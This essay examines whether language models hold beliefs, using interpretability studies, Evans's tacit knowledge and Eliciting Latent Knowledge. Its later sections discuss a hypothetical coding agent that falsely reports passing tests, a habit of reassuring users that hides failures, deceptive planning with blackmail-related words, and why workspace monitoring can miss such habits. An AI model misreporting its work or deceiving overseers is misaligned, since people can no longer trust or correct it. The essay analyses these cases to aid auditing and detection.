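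The internal format of the information matters much less on these last two views. They don't require the network to have a direction that represents truth, and finding one wouldn't by itself settle whether the network believes something. They also explain why an isolated state isn't a belief, since its effects on behavior are too narrow. But examining a model's internals can still help an interpretationist predict what it would do in untested situations.

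Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. They think the most serious difficulty is that a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and give different answers because it sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

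Isolation may also explain some of this instability. A model may use information when given one wording but not another, as with the facts that Calderon and colleagues found models had stored but couldn't always recall. An access table describes this better than either reply, because it doesn't require assuming that the model is lying or that there are two agents.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes models as having *quasi-beliefs*, which lets him discuss them without first settling what belief is. A model quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behavior as that of someone who believes it. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretationists define belief itself this way, whereas Chalmers is only introducing a term.

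The term "quasi-belief" is useful when we only want to know something like whether a model is writing code as if for Linux or Windows. It is less useful for isolated information, where different parts of a system's behavior point to different beliefs. For example, a typist may reach for the N key in one place while typing but mark it in another on a diagram. To say what the typist quasi-believes, we would have to decide which behavior counts for more.

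### Does a neural network have separate beliefs at all?

In 1990 Stich, with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon, used neural networks to argue that there may be no such things as beliefs. Their paper, *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, starts from the idea that we ordinarily treat beliefs as separate from one another. People can forget one fact and remember the rest, or have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. For example, a woman might have reason to go to her office both to read her email and to talk to her assistant, and we assume there's a fact about which reason she acted on.

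Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to classify 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained a second network on those 16 plus one more. They couldn't find any part of the second network that held the extra statement. Weights differed throughout between the two networks, and most of them helped to produce every answer, so it made little sense to ask which stored statement had caused a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

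One reply is that a network can mix everything together in its weights and still have separate patterns of activation. Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated this reply and objected that people keep their beliefs while they sleep, but a pattern of activation soon disappears. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a network's lasting beliefs, which would be in its weights, from its current judgments, which would be in its activations.

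Research on language models since then partly supports each side. Swapping France for China in the J-space changed a model's answers about the country's capital and language, so at least some active representations are separate enough to alter one at a time. Facts stored in the weights are harder to alter separately. Shi found that teaching a model a new fact about one person often damaged its answers about others, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have expected, although a better editing method reduced the damage.

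Chalmers also replies that beliefs and desires can help explain a system that isn't built around them. An interpretationist would go further and deny that ordinary talk of beliefs implies anything about separate internal parts.

The argument counts against subdoxastic states as much as beliefs. If we can't pick out a state that carries a particular piece of information, we can't say that the state is isolated. We could still say that the whole system uses the information for some tasks and not for others, which is what an access table records.

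### Tacit knowledge

There may be an intermediate status between merely containing information and believing it. Gareth Evans denied that speakers believe the principles behind their language, but thought they could know them *tacitly*. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which together make a hundred sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence, while another gives the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to the sentences, so a speaker's understanding of the sentences seems to fit both equally well.

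Evans thought we could decide between the theories by looking at what causes the speaker's understanding. Suppose a single state explains why the speaker understands all ten sentences that contain a certain name. Brain damage that destroyed this state would make the speaker unable to understand any of the ten, and a speaker who learned a new name from one or two sentences would understand the others. Such a speaker tacitly knows the theory with twenty words. Martin Davies developed this into the requirement of a *common causal source*. For a person to tacitly know a theory that derives several results from one principle, one state in the person must help produce all the corresponding responses.

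Davies doubted that typical neural networks met this requirement. Céline Budding disagrees in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, arguing that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, and that this concept can help researchers explain and change how the models behave.

Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited the weights of a model called GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so one part of the network seems to be a common source for both responses. But that source didn't affect every response that depends on the fact. When the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't supply the Eiffel Tower. The models in such studies also seemed to handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

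A common source of several responses has to help produce them, which a probe cannot establish. It is still much less than a belief, because all the responses may belong to a single task. Othello-GPT's representation of a square can help determine many different moves, and a typist's stored position of the N key guides the finger whatever the word. We can call this tacit knowledge and still deny that Othello-GPT or the typist can reason from it.

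### Whose belief is it?

Chalmers argues that researchers need *propositional interpretability*, which means finding out what attitudes a system has and toward which propositions. Finding its concepts isn't enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know whether the model has the proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition.

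He proposes *thought logging*, in which a program would list a model's most important attitudes as they occur. While playing chess, for example, a model might have the goal of winning, give a credence of 0.8 to the claim that a certain queen move will win, and then form the goal of making that move. Current methods are far from this, because a probe can usually detect only a proposition that a researcher has chosen in advance, and it is unclear how to train one to detect goals.

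Two models could have the same log even if one could use a belief for any purpose and the other could use it only for chess. The log would show this difference only if it also recorded what each attitude leads to. Chalmers's suggested extension, *reason logging*, would help because it records when one attitude plays a large part in forming another. An attitude that never supported conclusions outside one task would then be easy to identify.

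A log would also need to record whose attitude it was. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how models handle statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." A capable model says "blue" if you ask what Anna thinks and "red" if you ask about the cup. One way to do this would be to store "blue" with a label marking it as Anna's belief.

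They found no such label. Both colors go into the same kind of *value slot*, a small set of directions in the model's activations, and a separate *router* at the question determines which color the model reads out. In one test, they found directions that controlled answers about what a character believed, then inserted values along those directions while asking about reality. In three models, answers about reality moved 87 to 95 percent of the way toward the inserted value. Changing the router's setting for one kind of question had little effect on the other kind.

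The models could also work out beliefs that the text didn't state. If Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue, a model would infer that she thought it was blue. When the researchers changed the story so that someone else saw Ben paint it instead, this answer changed about 99 percent of the time. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a mechanism that models may use for this kind of inference. The model keeps copies of a piece of information at two places in the text, and uses the later copy to find the earlier one when it needs what is stored there.

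A probe that reads "the cup is blue" from the value slot doesn't establish what the model believes, even if changing the slot changes the model's answers. The slot doesn't distinguish Anna's view from the facts of the story. The model doesn't necessarily believe those facts either, since it can keep track of what is real in a novel without taking any of it to be true.

### Lying, mistaken or neither?

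Suppose a coding agent tells you that its changes passed all the tests, but a probe decodes from its activations that one test failed. Lying is, roughly, saying something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. So the agent lied only if it believed that a test had failed, and that depends on what else the information about the failed test can affect.

The agent might also leave the failed test out of its summary, avoid running it again, and warn another agent not to build on that part of the code. It would then be using the information for several purposes, some unrelated to its answer to you, and that answer would be a lie if models can lie at all.

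Now suppose the information affects only how the agent formats the test log. The agent builds on the faulty code and gives the same wrong answer however you ask. It is mistaken rather than lying, even though one of its internal states encodes the failure. Likewise, a typist who puts the N key in the wrong place isn't lying just because its correct position is stored in memory. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers incorrectly, its earlier layers may still have worked out which statements are true, but that information may be gone, or in a different form, by the time the model produces its answer. A lie detector that relied on the earlier layers would then raise a false alarm.

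The agent may not represent the tests as having passed, either. It may write "all tests passed" only because reports like this usually end that way. In that case the sentence is false, but the agent is neither lying nor mistaken, because it has no belief about the tests.

If the agent gives the right answer when you ask it to go through the tests one by one, its information was only temporarily isolated. We would say that a person in this position had overlooked something they knew. But a liar might also give the right answer under close questioning, so the answer doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the failure or lied about it. Its behavior before you asked is better evidence. If it was already working around the failure, it hadn't overlooked it.

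The hardest case is one in which the isolated state causes the false statement. Training that rewarded good news might have given the agent a habit of reassuring people whenever it detects a failed test. Removing the state that encodes the failure would stop the reassurance, but the agent couldn't use that state for anything else. The agent wouldn't be lying in the ordinary sense, since it wouldn't believe that a test had failed. But it wouldn't be making an innocent mistake either, because it would mislead people specifically when a test had failed. The user would be no better off than if the agent had lied, and a method that detects only beliefs contrary to the agent's statements would miss the problem.

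Finally, the probe may have found a representation of someone else's view. If another agent had claimed that a test failed, our agent might represent the claim and reasonably disbelieve it.

We can't settle these cases by asking the model more questions. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's confidence in a statement as the probability that it will agree, divided by the probability that it will either agree or disagree:

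cr(p) = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

They say this works only for the beliefs a model reveals and fails for a model that lies. It would also give the same result for a liar, a mistaken agent and one repeating a phrase, if all three were equally likely to say that the tests had passed. To tell them apart, we would have to alter the information about the failed test and see which of the agent's actions change.

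Some audits don't require us to decide whether a model is lying. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. A candidate's gender might affect its recommendations while it gives unrelated reasons for them. If the state that encodes gender is isolated from what the model can report, the model's explanation may be sincere. The hiring would still be discriminatory, so an auditor should look for the effect of gender whether or not the model believes anything about it.

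### Finding out what a model knows

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked how to get a model to report what it knows when we can't check the answer. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with a camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The system may have predicted the theft in order to predict the camera image, but people watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

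*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers training a *reporter*, a component added to an AI system to answer questions using the system's internal states. One reporter might translate what the system knows, while another might work out what a human observer would believe and say that. Both could do equally well in training because their answers agree wherever people can judge correctly, so rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that we get the translator.

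The experiments with Anna and the cup make this worry more concrete. Models already represent what an observer could infer from what she saw, and the value they store for that inference has no label distinguishing it from a fact. A reporter could therefore give us an observer's opinion by using a representation the model already has.

A model may withhold information that it could report, or the information may be isolated from the processes that produce its reports. Rewarding honesty might solve the first problem but not the second. A model trained to say whatever it believes could be honest and still not mention the theft, if it could use its prediction of the theft only to predict pictures. To learn about the theft, we would need a probe or training that made the prediction available for report.

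But an isolated state can still be useful to us. If we can learn from it that the diamond is gone, we can call the police whether or not the model believed it. Whether the model believes it matters when we want to predict what the model will do with the information, or to decide whether it has been honest.

A model may also have no single answer to elicit. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests that a model's beliefs, when it has them, come from many internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. The paper proposes training several probes together on related statements and measuring how incoherent the probes remain as a group. High incoherence might mean that the model has no settled belief about these statements, or only that the probes haven't found the right rules. The method is only a proposal, but an advantage is that it allows for a model with no belief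 about the matter.

### Why watching the workspace isn't enough

If a model reasons with the same information it can report, watching the J-space might reveal dishonesty. This should work best for deception that takes some planning. Removing J-space content made the model much worse at answering questions with an unspoken step, so a model will probably also use the J-space to work out what you believe and what to say to mislead you. The words "fake" and "leverage" appeared in the J-space when the model had a chance to blackmail someone.

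Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that such monitoring would be sufficient. In their experiments, continuing a passage in Spanish and breaking lines in the right places didn't seem to depend on the J-space, so a harmful habit that training had made equally routine might not show up there. The coding agent that automatically reassures people about failed tests could be an example.

The J-lens also lists words without showing how they fit together. The words "test", "failed" and "hide" might appear because the agent plans to hide a failure, because it suspects another agent of hiding one, or because it is deciding not to hide one.

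A word can also appear when the model isn't using it, as "Spanish" did while the model continued the Spanish passage. So an auditor who sees a worrying word has to change the representation and check what happens. If no worrying word appears, the auditor still has to test the model's habits directly.
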